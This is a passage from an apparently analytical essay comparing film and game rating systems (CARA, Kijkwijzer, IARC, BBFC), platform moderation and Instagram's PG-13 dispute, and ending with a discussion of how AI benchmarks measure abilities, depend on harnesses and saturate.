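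100 × 1.01<sup>*n*</sup>

It doubles when 1.01<sup>*n*</sup> = 2, which gives *n* = ln 2 / ln 1.01, or about 70 films.

| Borderline films admitted | Limit if raters compare each film with the last one | Limit if raters compare each film with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 | 142 | 101 |
| 70 | 201 | 101 |
| 140 | 403 | 101 |

If ten of the films CARA rates each year fall on the border between PG-13 and R, and each is allowed 1% more violence than the last, the limit doubles in seven years. Nobody would notice the difference between two consecutive borderline films, but a parent who last saw a PG-13 film seven years ago would notice that the violence had doubled.

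The drift depends on the steps going the same way. If half of the borderline films were 1% stronger than the one before and half were 1% weaker, the limit would still be about 100 after 70 films. In practice most of the pressure is upward, because producers usually want the milder rating, have no reason to cut more than they must, and can appeal only against ratings that seem too strict.

Raters could prevent the drift by keeping a few films from the first year and comparing every new film with those. The limit would then stay at 101 however many films they admitted. But it would also stay there if parents changed their minds, which would defeat the purpose of the ratings. As a compromise, raters could reset the limit each year by asking parents. With ten borderline films a year, it could rise by at most about 10.5% before the next correction.

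The same arithmetic applies to AI. A developer that asked only whether each new model was much more dangerous than the last could approve a long series of small increases in danger.

### Drift or changing values

Valenti called the Harvard study "deeply flawed" because it assumed society had not changed. He asked whether Americans still had the same "acceptability bar" as fifteen years earlier. He gave *Midnight Cowboy* as an example, telling Esensten that what people found grossly offensive in 1969 was less offensive in 2004.

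This reply is good but incomplete. If parents have become more tolerant of violence, a fixed PG-13 standard would no longer reflect their views. Thompson and Yokota showed that the content of films had changed, but they could not tell from that alone whether the raters had made a mistake.

But the reply can excuse any change unless somebody measures what parents think. It also doesn't help parents who rely on memory. Thompson warned that anyone who judges PG-13 by the films of a decade ago is "in for some surprises", and that is true even if the raters have followed public opinion perfectly.

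To tell whether raters are drifting or faithfully tracking parents' standards, researchers would need to ask parents the same questions over many years. They could describe the same imaginary films each time and see where parents drew the line between PG-13 and R. If the raters' line moved with the parents' line, the raters were probably tracking, but if it moved while the parents' line stayed put, they were drifting.

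CARA's own surveys come close to this for swearing. In the 2018 survey, parents drew the line between PG-13 and R at about three uses of the F-word. In a similar exercise in autumn 2022, with 1,500 parents and 16 imaginary films, parents were evenly split between the two ratings at five uses. CARA may have worded the task or calculated the result differently, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Taken at face value, it means parents became more tolerant in four years while the expletive rule still drew the line at two.

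In the 2022 survey, more than half of the parents called gun violence inappropriate for a PG-13 film, although it had been common in popular PG-13 films for years. So the raters seem to be stricter than parents about repeated swearing and more lenient about guns, which is hard to explain if they simply follow what parents want.

The wording of the questions makes this less certain. In the same survey, about six in ten parents accepted "action/fantasy violence" in a PG-13 film, more than accepted any other content. A superhero film in which soldiers fire at aliens contains both gun violence and fantasy violence, but parents who object to gun violence on a questionnaire may be thinking of a school shooting. Parents also rated the imaginary superhero films only slightly more leniently than other films with the same content, so the genre by itself explains little. Movieguide's *Parents' Top Concern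 in Movies Has Not Changed* reports that, in an earlier survey, parents thought the ratings were most accurate about violence.

Parents' opinions and film ratings can influence each other, which makes it hard to tell whether raters are following parents. If raters allow a little more violence in PG-13 films, parents see more of it, get used to it, and say in the next survey that they find it acceptable. The raters can then truthfully say that they are following parents. If surveys showed tolerance rising before violence rose in films, the raters probably followed parents' opinions. If tolerance rose only afterwards, and mainly among parents who watched many PG-13 films, the raters may have changed those opinions.

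### Whether people stop noticing

*Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (Romer et al., 2014) tested how quickly parents get used to strong content. The researchers showed 1,000 parents six short scenes of violence or sex from popular films, in random order, and asked after each how old a child should be to see the film. After the first scene, the average answer was 16.9 years for violence and 17.2 for sex. After the last, about twenty minutes later, it was 13.9 and 14.0, a shift from roughly an R rating to roughly a PG-13.

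Parents who had watched 11 or more films in the previous week lowered the minimum age at which they would let a child see a film even further, from 16.6 years to 12, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Parents become less sensitive to violence and sex in movies, study finds* (2014). CARA's raters watch about that many films every week. Romer suggested that a rater might move a film from R to PG-13 "just by watching it a second time", even if the producer had not cut it. CARA can space out repeat screenings to prevent this.

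Because the order was random, the later scenes were not milder than the earlier ones, so the change came from the parents. But they may not have become less sensitive. A parent who has seen only one violent scene has nothing to compare it with, and may choose a cautious age at first and a lower one after seeing the others. The experiment also cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day. If raters recover overnight, the problem is much smaller than if they never do.

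The team did not find the effect again in a similar experiment. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) showed 610 parents four 90-second scenes of gun violence after removing the blood and suffering. Half saw justified shootings, as in *Taken*, and half saw less justified ones, as in *Training Day*. This time parents did not become much more permissive from scene to scene, and they grew more upset rather than less. The researchers noted that these parents had seen fewer scenes and were more permissive to begin with.

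Whether the violence seemed justified mattered more. The researchers estimated that a fairly relaxed 40-year-old parent who had already seen the film and had a 14-year-old child would allow the justified violence from about age 15 and the unjustified violence from just under 16. Parents who often went to the cinema gave lower ages, although people who do not mind violence may simply go more often.

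Ages of 15 and 16 fit the American system poorly because no rating begins at 15. They are below the age at which an R stops applying, so Romer and colleagues accepted them as consistent with a PG-13. But a parent who takes the "13" literally will think a film suitable two or three years earlier than these parents did. Some of the apparent leniency may therefore come from having too few categories, which raters cannot fix by voting more carefully.

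CARA could test whether its raters lose sensitivity by comparing the first votes of new raters with those of raters in their sixth year on the same films. If the experienced raters regularly chose milder ratings, they would probably have got used to the content. CARA could also show new raters an obscure PG-13 film from 1995 without telling them its rating. Their votes would show whether the panel's standards had changed, but not whether parents' standards had changed too.

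### The charge of harshness towards sex

Kirby Dick's 2006 documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* accused the raters of treating sex more severely than violence. The actress Maria Bello, who had filmed an explicit love scene for *The Cooler*, described learning that the film had received an NC-17. A couple of months earlier she had seen an R-rated horror film in which someone cut out a woman's breast implant in the first ten minutes, and she could not see why that film deserved the milder rating. A director in the documentary said that the length of a woman's orgasm had pushed a film towards an NC-17.

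Anecdotes like these can't establish a pattern, since film-makers whose ratings seemed fair had no reason to appear. But Thompson and Yokota also found some evidence that the ratings were more lenient about violence than about sex, and Nalkur and colleagues found that raters kept explicit sex out of PG-13 much more consistently than they did explicit violence.

The association says that parents want it this way, and its surveys support this up to a point. In the results Movieguide reported, graphic sex scenes were parents' greatest concern, at 80%. PSB Insights' *Parents' views on movie ratings*, the pollster's own summary, lists nudity, graphic sex and sexual assault among the content parents were most likely to call inappropriate for PG-13. If most parents reject Bello's view that a loving scene is less harmful than a bloody one, the raters have no duty to act on it.

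But Bello's complaint was slightly different. She objected to an NC-17, which would have kept out 17-year-olds even with a parent, whereas the surveys show that parents don't want explicit sex in PG-13 films. In the 2022 survey, a majority of parents thought graphic sex scenes and full nudity appropriate for an R, which shows that concern about sex is not enough to justify an NC-17. The survey does not show that the raters misjudged *The Cooler*, because those parents might still have found it too explicit for an R.

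The 2014 experiment is also awkward for the association because when parents saw actual scenes, their first answers were only 0.3 years stricter for sex than for violence. The comparison is rough, since the scenes were not matched for intensity. Still, parents may worry much more about the phrase "graphic sex scenes" than about the sex scenes in popular films.

Parents also disagree with one another. According to Movie Mom's *The MPAA Reveals Some Details of its Famously Secretive Rating System*, Joan Graves, who led the ratings board, said that parents in the South were most troubled by irreverent uses of Jesus Christ's name, parents in the Midwest by nudity and sex, and parents on the coasts by violence. A director in Los Angeles could know hundreds of parents and sincerely believe that the raters had their priorities wrong. A single national rating will disappoint somebody, and it mainly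 harms films whose content offends the larger group.

### Secrecy and what has changed since

The documentary's other main charge was that nobody outside the system could hold the raters to account. The association has partly addressed this. Movie Mom reported in 2015 that Graves was the only member of the board whose name was public. CARA now also names its senior raters and publishes its surveys.

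CARA has also become more open about smoking. Thompson and Yokota found smoking in 79% of the films they studied, but none of the rating descriptors mentioned it. By 2023, the descriptor for *Asteroid City* did mention smoking. CARA's surveys now ask parents about tobacco and vaping too.

The descriptors are still hard to compare. In 2004 Thompson and Yokota complained that nobody had standardised them, so researchers could not tell how much violence a given phrase indicated. In 2018 Graves told Paste that there was no definitive list, because the raters wrote each descriptor to fit the film. This helps parents, who learned more from the descriptor for *Twister* than they would have from a stock phrase. But parents cannot look up whether "strong violence" is worse than "intense violence". CARA could define the twenty or so most common phrases publicly and still let raters add details.

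None of these changes deals directly with drift. A named senior rater can become used to violence as easily as an anonymous one. Publishing surveys helps more, because outsiders can compare parents' answers with the films that raters put in PG-13. The surveys would be even more useful if CARA asked the same questions each time.

### Studios and independents

Piepenburg notes that critics have also accused the system of favouring the large studios. There is money at stake in a film's rating. Between 2000 and 2011, films that anyone could see without an adult earned an average of $67 million in the United States, compared with $34 million for films rated R or NC-17. PG-13 films have taken nearly half of American box-office income since 1995, while R-rated films have taken only 27%, though there were almost twice as many of them.

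These figures overstate what a rating is worth to any particular film, because studios spend more on films designed for a wide audience, and those films would probably earn more under any rating. But a producer with an expensive film near the border still has a strong reason to seek the PG-13.

The MPA has a say in who leads CARA, which gives reason to suspect that CARA favours the MPA's member studios, although under its rules those studios take no part in deciding ratings. CARA is also funded by fees that depend partly on a company's yearly income from films. The fees give less reason for suspicion than they seem to, because member studios cannot take their business elsewhere and independents can. If CARA wanted to keep customers who might leave, it would favour the independents.

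A studio can get milder ratings than an independent director even if the raters treat both alike. It may release a dozen films a year, so its staff learn which shots trouble the raters, whereas an independent may go through the process once. Suppose a studio and an independent each get an R for a fight scene. The studio's editor knows that a two-second close-up of a wound led to the R, removes it and gets a PG-13. The independent trims ten seconds from the wrong part of the scene and keeps the R. Researchers who counted the violence in the released versions would find the two films about equally violent, although the studio's film has the milder rating.

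For that reason, researchers who compare released films could easily mistake skill for bias. A better test would use the versions that companies first submitted. Coders would score each film's content without knowing who had made it, and researchers would then check whether raters had given studio films milder first votes than independent films with the same scores. CARA could supply the ballots and any early versions it has kept.

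The rating criteria may help large studios more than any preference among the raters does. A drama can lose its PG-13 rating over a few swear words, while an action film can keep one despite long scenes of bloodless shooting. *The King's Speech* (2010), about a king's treatment for a stammer, got an R because its hero swears repeatedly during a therapy session. Large studios make most of the expensive action films, while directors of small dramas are more likely to want frank language or sex. The criteria would therefore favour large studios even if raters applied them equally to every film without knowing who had made it.

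## Classification by questionnaire and published guidelines

In the Netherlands, film companies and broadcasters rate their own productions with a questionnaire that leaves much less to judgement than a vote by CARA's raters. The Dutch industry founded an institute, NICAM, in 1999 to develop the system, called Kijkwijzer ("viewing guide"), and introduced the labels in 2001. A trained coder who works for the company watches the film and answers questions about its content, and a computer program turns the answers into an age label.

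The coder never has to say what age the film suits. The label also has a narrower purpose than an American rating. It warns that a film could harm children below a certain age, whereas CARA's raters predict what most parents would find suitable.

### From answers to an age label

Coders answer sixty questions about violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drug and alcohol abuse, and coarse language, according to Kijkwijzer's explanation of the system. Each subject gets an age, and the highest becomes the film's label. Better Internet for Kids' *Viewing Guide* lists seven possible labels: all ages, 6, 9, 12, 14, 16 and 18. A pictogram beside the age shows which subject produced it. If several subjects tie, up to three pictograms appear.

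Suppose a coder watches a family drama about a boy whose dog dies. The ages in this example are invented.

| Subject | What the coder reports | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | One fist fight, with a visible injury | 9 |
| Fear | The dog's death, with the boy screaming | 12 |
| Sex | A kiss | All ages |
| Discrimination | None | All ages |
| Drugs and alcohol | None | All ages |
| Coarse language | Occasional swearing | 6 |

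The film is rated 12 and gets the pictogram for fear. If the distributor cuts the dog's death and the age for fear drops to 6, the film's rating drops to 9 because of the fight. Cutting only the fight would leave the rating and pictogram unchanged.

The questionnaire does not add together the ages for different subjects, so a film that reaches 12 on all six gets the same label as one that reaches 12 on fear alone, although many parents would find the first film much rougher. CARA's raters can account for such a combination because they vote on the film as a whole.

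### How often the coders get it right

NICAM tests its roughly 300 coders every year on one film or television episode and compares their answers with its own. It also checks a sample of the labels that companies have already issued. Mulder, van Mil and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluatie NICAM*, an evaluation required by Dutch law, reported these results:

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
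| Coders who classified the test title correctly | 74% | 63% | 85% | 77% |
| Correct labels, cinema films | 100% | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Correct labels, television | 90% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| Correct labels, video on demand | 67% | 87% | 71% | 89% |

The evaluators concluded that the labels were reliable. That seems generous for 2016, when more than a third of trained coders misclassified the test title. But each test used a single title, so a high error rate in one year may only mean that NICAM had picked a difficult title.

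Coders can also make mistakes because there are so many questions. If a coder had a 99% chance of answering each of sixty questions correctly, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of a perfect form would be 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 55%. Most of those mistakes would not change the label, because it depends only on the subject with the highest age. Many questions are also trivial for any given film.

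These percentages are not comparable with kappa, which measures agreement between two coders and corrects for chance. They show only how often coders matched NICAM's answers, so a coder who correctly judged a scene that NICAM misjudged would count as wrong.

Complaints imply a much lower error rate than the spot checks do. In 2018 companies issued 8,092 labels and changed only 29 of them, or 0.36%, after a complaint. Mulder and colleagues treated the low rate as a good sign, but the spot checks found between 7% and 14% of labels wrong that year, depending on the medium. If those rates held for all 8,092 labels, between about 570 and 1,130 were wrong. Some of the errors may have been minor, but most of them evidently drew no successful complaint.

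The way coders apply a questionnaire can also change over time. In 2004 the parents' association Ouders & Coo complained that ten films had labels that were too low. The responsible minister found no sign of inaccuracy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In 2011 a member of the Dutch parliament, the Tweede Kamer, asked the government about the association's newer claim that coders had become looser with the checklist over the years. This could happen even if the questions stayed the same, because coders still have to judge, for example, whether an injury looks serious.

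This kind of drift is easy to test. NICAM could have today's coders fill in the 2001 questionnaire for a film from 2001, then compare their answers with the original ones. If today's coders reported less violence, coders would have become more lenient.

In a 2017 survey, 94% of Dutch parents called the labels' age advice fairly or completely reliable, but only 60% agreed with it often or always. These answers are compatible, because a parent may accept that a scene could frighten many nine-year-olds and still know that it would not frighten their own.

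A reliable label also does little good if sellers ignore it. In *Horen, zien en verkrijgen?*, Gosselt, van Hoof and colleagues (2008) sent 11- and 15-year-olds to buy or rent films and games, or buy cinema tickets, labelled for people older than them. Sellers refused in only 14% of 528 attempts. Cinemas refused most often, in 28% of attempts. When sellers asked for identification but not for the child's age, they still completed the sale in six of nine cases.

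### One questionnaire, many ratings

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which rates video games in the United States, turned to a questionnaire because it could not keep up with the number of games. Around 2010 its head, Pat Vance, asked her raters to break down "the subjective process that happens in our brains" into multiple-choice questions that developers could answer themselves. In *Part 7* of an oral history that the ESRB commissioned, Harris (2020) records that two of the senior staff were sure the questionnaire would never work.

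The staff went through many versions, adjusting both the questions and how combinations of answers produced a rating. Vance judged the result "pretty good", though not perfect. In 2011 the ESRB began using it for downloadable console games and then for mobile apps.

Companies with large app stores wanted a rating system that worked worldwide. Vance realised that rating bodies in different countries looked at much the same content and differed mostly in how much they objected to it. She thought Europeans minded sex and nudity less than Americans did, for example. The bodies could therefore share one questionnaire, and each could use its own algorithm to turn the answers into a rating. In 2014 the ESRB and rating bodies from Europe, Germany and Brazil formed the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) to do this.

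Suppose a developer reports that a game contains brief nudity and mild cartoon violence. The North American algorithm might give it a stricter rating because of the nudity, while the European one might give it a milder rating based only on the violence. Since both would use the same answers, the difference could come only from the algorithms, not from a rater missing something.

Classification by questionnaire separates two tasks that CARA's raters do together. The developer reports what is in the game, and each rating body decides in advance how much that content matters. If a body later became more worried about gambling, it could change its algorithm and recalculate old ratings from the stored answers, but only if those answers included the right details. An answer that a game "contains gambling" would not help a body that wanted to distinguish poker for points from poker for money.

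Google Play, the app store for Android phones, began using the system in March 2015, when it had two million apps. Vance recalled that IARC rated more games on the first day than the ESRB had in its entire history. No panel of people could have rated that many. Kaplow's argument that rules are worth writing when people use them often fits well here, since the work of writing the questionnaire's many drafts was very small per app when spread across two million apps.

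IARC's *FAQs* explain that developers pay nothing, usually finish the questionnaire within minutes and get their ratings immediately. App stores pay a licence fee. Rating bodies do not look at an app before its release, but they monitor the ratings afterwards, and IARC can send corrections straight to the stores. The *FAQs* give no error rate, so it is hard to know how much the speed reduces accuracy.

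Ratings are harder to correct on boxed games than on apps, because the label is already on the box. A questionnaire alone decides an app's rating, but for boxed games PEGI, the European rating body, uses a similar questionnaire only to produce a provisional rating. NICAM's staff then review games with a provisional 3 or 7, and a British body reviews those with a 12, 16 or 18. Either body can change the rating before the game goes on sale.

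### Guidelines that the public helps revise

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) publishes detailed guidelines but leaves the final decision to its staff. They rate films U (suitable for all), PG, 12A, 15 or 18. Children under 12 can see a 12A film with an adult. In 2024 the BBFC classified 1,256 films for cinemas, the most in its history.

The guidelines still contain much open-ended language. The BBFC's *A Guide to Sex* says that films rated U may include "very mild" sexual behaviour, such as kissing. A U film should also be unlikely to unsettle a four-year-old, although the guide notes that nobody can predict what might upset a particular child. The example of kissing makes "very mild" clearer to film-makers, and the BBFC adds case studies of actual films. But staff still have to decide whether a given scene is more like the examples at U or those at PG.

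The BBFC revises its guidelines every four or five years, after consulting the public. For the latest version, in force since May 1, 2024, its researchers consulted 12,000 people across the UK in 2023. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* describes an online survey, focus groups, film screenings and parties at which teenagers watched clips with their friends. The researchers used 33 complete films, 28 trailers and 151 clips. Participants could therefore react to actual scenes, which avoids some of the problems with asking parents about a phrase like "gun violence".

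The revision made some criteria stricter and others more lenient:

| Content | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Violence | May need a higher rating in any category, especially if intense |
| Sex scenes on the border of 12A and 15 | More likely to get a 15 |
| Sex references on the border of 15 and 18 | More lenient in some cases, especially in comedy |
| Cannabis at 12A | More lenient, if not detailed, glamorised or frequent |
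| Solvent misuse | More lenient |
| Terms such as "bitch" and "son of a bitch" | May need a higher rating |

ITV News' *Film censors to get tougher on violence and sex* (2024) reported that two early James Bond films, *From Russia With Love* and *Goldfinger*, could move from PG to 12A. In the United States, studies of film violence have mostly found raters becoming more lenient. The British revision shows that a board can also openly become stricter if it consults the public at fixed intervals.

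The consultation left some decisions to the BBFC. People broadly supported the way it already classified violence, but they were more worried about violence than in 2019. The BBFC responded by allowing higher ratings when a scene is particularly intense. Another board could have read the same answers as a reason to change nothing. Staff must also judge which scenes are intense enough for a higher rating.

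In the BBFC's research, 87% of parents and carers agreed with its ratings all or most of the time, while 60% of Dutch parents agreed with Kijkwijzer often or always. The surveys covered different countries and used different wording, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But ratings are plausibly closer to parents' views when people judge a whole film by guidelines based on public opinion than when the ratings come from a questionnaire about possible harm.

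### Why Facebook gave up on gut feeling

Facebook's first moderators had less guidance than the BBFC's staff. The legal scholar Kate Klonick interviewed people who had built the system for *The New Governors* (2018), her history of how internet platforms came to govern speech. They described about a page of instructions that listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people. Moderators also deleted any other post that made them feel bad in their gut.

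Facebook's moderators could rely on gut reactions while they were a small group with similar backgrounds. They could ask a colleague about a difficult photograph, and they probably shared many assumptions about what was offensive. But users and posts increased quickly, the users came from more countries, and the company hired moderators in many places. Two moderators on different continents could react in opposite ways to the same picture of a woman in a swimsuit. Around 2009 and 2010, Facebook's staff wrote a long internal rulebook, a change that Klonick describes as a move from standards to rules.

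A written rulebook is more valuable when staff turnover is high. A rater at CARA can spend up to seven years learning how colleagues judge violence, but a moderator who leaves after a few months has little time to learn anything that is not written down, and most of what they do learn is lost when they go.

The rules worked badly when a picture's meaning depended on its context. In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted the famous photograph of a naked girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it because it showed a nude child. The company argued that it was hard to allow such a picture in one case and not in others, then restored the photograph after widespread protests.

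Anyone judging the photograph by intuition would have seen the difference, much as people see that Fuller's truck on a pedestal does not break the rule against vehicles in the park. But Facebook reasonably worried that thousands of moderators would not agree about which pictures of nude children were historically important. Later that year the company promised to allow more material that was newsworthy or important to the public, even if it broke the rules. This let moderators consider some of the context the rules had excluded, but it also brought back an open-ended standard.

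### Whether Instagram could borrow PG-13

Facebook's owner, Meta, later tried to explain one of its rulebooks by comparing it to the American film ratings. On October 14, 2025, it announced that Instagram's accounts for teenagers would be "guided by" PG-13. The Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) reports that the association's chairman, Charles Rivkin, objected on the day of the announcement. Two weeks later the association sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, and on November 6 Rivkin argued against Meta in *The Washington Post*.

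In its letter, the association called Meta's claims "false and highly misleading" (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'*). It argued that nothing could be "guided by" PG-13 without the process behind the rating, in which parents watch an entire film and assess it, whereas Instagram seemed to rely heavily on AI and other automated tools. The association also feared that parents disappointed by Instagram would lose trust in film ratings.

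Meta replied that it knew social media was different from films and had never meant to suggest that the association had rated anything on Instagram. It said it had compared its policies with the published PG-13 criteria because parents already knew the rating. In December it changed "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+".

On March 31, 2026, the two sides announced a settlement. Meta agreed to substantially reduce its references to PG-13 and to add a disclaimer that the association does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram and that Meta's moderation systems "are not the same as a movie ratings board". Meta did not agree to change what teenagers see, and its spokesperson said the policies would stay as they were. The settlement did not determine whether Meta's system came close to PG-13.

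Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram's Use Of 'PG-13'* criticised both Meta and the MPAA. It argued that nobody had really believed a panel of parents was rating influencers' videos, and that film ratings were too inconsistent to be worth protecting so fiercely. It also argued that comparing Instagram's moderation to film ratings had never made sense, because a panel that watches a whole 90-minute film has a very different job from a company that moderates hundreds of millions of short posts a day for teenagers in Kansas, Berlin and Lagos.

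The association's argument about process goes too far. People often apply criteria that somebody else wrote. A school could use CARA's published rules to choose films for a class of thirteen-year-olds and fairly describe its choices as guided by PG-13. The films it chose would show whether it had applied the rules well. Meta and the association could have tested Instagram in a similar way, by showing a sample of posts to parents who did not know which ones Meta allowed teenagers to see.

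The association's better argument is that a feed differs from a film. CARA's clearest rule allows a PG-13 film one strong sexual expletive. If Instagram allowed one in each video, a teenager who watched 200 short videos in an evening could hear 200. Meta could ban the word altogether, but then it would no longer be following the PG-13 rule. The vaguer criteria are even harder to transfer. Raters ask whether violence is persistent over a whole film, and a ten-second clip is too short for anything in it to persist.

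NICAM found the same problem when it studied whether Kijkwijzer could work on Instagram and TikTok. Its *Onderzoek toepassing Kijkwijzer voor social mediaplatforms Instagram en TikTok* (2023) reports that the experts NICAM interviewed thought there was very little chance of getting people to fill in a questionnaire before posting. People upload clips almost as soon as they have filmed them, and answering the questions could take longer than watching the clip. Dutch policy also covered only about 180 large accounts, while the most harmful material tended to come from smaller ones.

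The experts were at least as worried about the order in which teenagers see videos. After a teenager watches one video about dieting, a recommendation algorithm may offer more, and then videos that promote eating disorders. A reviewer might approve each of the early videos separately and still think that a child should not watch fifty in a row. Film raters do not face this problem, because every viewer sees the same scenes in the same order.

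Meta has also applied the comparison to its chatbots. Mosseri and Wang (2025) wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that Meta's AI should not give teenagers replies that would feel out of place in a film suitable for their age. This is a sensible first guide to language and sexual content. But unlike a film character speaking to a whole audience, a chatbot answers one teenager, who may be lonely or in danger and may act on the reply. Meta has separate rules for self-harm, suicide and disordered eating, which suggests it does not expect film ratings to cover everything.

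### How the written systems compare with CARA

These systems differ mainly in who describes the content, who decides how it affects the rating, and whether anyone checks the rating before the public sees it.

| System | Who describes the content | What decides the rating | Outside check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA | A panel of parents | The panel's vote | Yes |
| BBFC | The board's staff | The staff's judgement, using published guidelines | Yes |
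| Kijkwijzer | A coder who works for the company | An algorithm | No |
| PEGI, boxed games | The publisher | An algorithm, then human reviewers | Yes |
| IARC, apps | The developer | One algorithm for each region | No |

Of these systems, only Kijkwijzer has a published record of how often its coders are right. It may still be less consistent than CARA, whose raters might do better than 63% to 85% on a similar test, but CARA keeps its ballots confidential, so outsiders can't check. Kijkwijzer's algorithm always gives the same label for the same answers, so any inconsistency must come from the answers, and NICAM can look for it there.

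The written systems are also far cheaper for companies. A Dutch distributor with one coder and ten films would pay NICAM €150 for membership, €250 for the coder's training and support, and €46 for each film, or €860 in all. CARA can charge $27,000 for a single big-budget film. The Dutch total leaves out the coder's wages, but would probably still be below CARA's price with them included.

NICAM can revise its criteria faster than the BBFC. Its committee of academics made eleven recommendations between 2015 and 2018, and in 2018 it proposed changing the questions to deal with injured animals and suicide in series for teenagers. The BBFC's longer cycle gives parents and film-makers more time to learn the criteria. CARA's raters can change fastest, since they can respond to a shift in parents' opinions at their next screening, but parents may not learn of the change until they have seen several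 films.

A company that wants a milder rating can cheat more easily when it answers a questionnaire about its own film than when it submits the film to CARA. It might describe a serious injury as a minor one on the questionnaire, but CARA's raters would see the injury for themselves.

The penalties for false answers vary. The ESRB can fine publishers up to $1 million for hiding content in a physical game, but for apps it relies on quick corrections. Dutch companies paid 12 fines between 2015 and 2018, while issuing more than 25,000 labels. The low number of fines may mean that most coders are honest, or that few people check their answers. NICAM's complaints committee usually begins with a warning, so a company would risk little by giving misleading answers once.

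Companies can also try to influence the questionnaire itself. One lenient question could lower the labels of hundreds of films, even if every coder answered honestly. NICAM's governing board has the final say over Kijkwijzer's criteria, and every member except the independent chair comes from the media industry. Mulder and colleagues doubted that this arrangement protected the public interest well enough.

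## What AI benchmarks measure and where they stop working

An AI benchmark is a little like Kijkwijzer's questionnaire, because its designers decide how to score the answers before they see the case. Kijkwijzer relies on a Dutch coder to describe the film honestly, while a benchmark tests the model directly. But a good score can still mislead people as much as a false answer on a form if the designers chose the wrong questions.

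### From an ability to a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the ability its designers want to measure, the tasks that stand in for that ability, and the scoring method. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are school maths word problems, and a model gets a point when its answer exactly matches the correct one.

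Readers of a benchmark score cannot see most of the choices behind it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. Its maker, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, wants to know how efficiently a player learns something new, so it compares the number of actions a player takes to finish each level with a human baseline, the number that people took. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula squares the ratio of the baseline to the player's count, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level rather than 50%.

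To set the baseline, ARC Prize invited 458 members of the public to 90-minute sessions in San Francisco and gave them one attempt at each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player's performance. ARC Prize later switched to the median player, partly because one person's lucky early choice could set a baseline that others had no chance of reaching. The switch and another small scoring change together raised scores by only half a percentage point, but a score of 100% now meant matching a typical successful player rather than one of the best. The median also leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level, and in one public game only 2 of 14 players reached the end.

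A company that wants to base a decision on a benchmark must also choose a threshold. One of Anthropic's tests of research ability measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code. Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up with forty. Outsiders could time the code themselves, but they would have to trust Anthropic's conversion into hours.

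### What benchmarks do well

Anyone with access to the tasks and the model can repeat a benchmark. CARA cannot repeat a film rating in the same way, because the nine parents who rated the film have already seen it. Researchers can also give the same tasks to models from rival companies, or to a model released two years later. A survey of employees allows this comparison only if the same people have worked with all the models.

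Outside checking is perhaps the greatest advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released later in 2026, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The figure appears near the top, and a footnote mentions that OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects the model to the test, changed two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with one that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

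Both scores are valid. The lower one is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, and the higher one is closer to what a customer would get. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's headline would not know how much the harness affected the score. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, so repeating the test is expensive.

Such checks work best when outsiders can see the result for each task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that missing task-level results make benchmarks' other weaknesses worse. A reader who knows only that a model scored 80% cannot tell whether it failed the hardest tasks or the badly written ones.

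### Saturation

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%. The test still distinguishes between these three models, but a successor to Astra could score at most 2.4 percentage points higher, however much better it was at mathematics.

ARC-AGI-3 became saturated within months with one harness, the software around the model. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model that ARC Prize tested scored below 1%. By the time Astra was released, all six settings for how long the model reasoned scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the second harness. With the standard harness, the same settings scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, so whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends partly on the harness.

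Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best models and divided it by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is

exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the two models have the same score and approaches 0 as the gap becomes clearer. The researchers classed values of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

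That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. The square root is about 32, which gives an error of 8.2 percentage points, an *R* of 0.49 and an index of 0.79, which is high. With all 1,000 questions, the error would be 1.5 points, *R* would be 2.8 and the index would be below 0.001. When the researchers used the full number of questions on their own data, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

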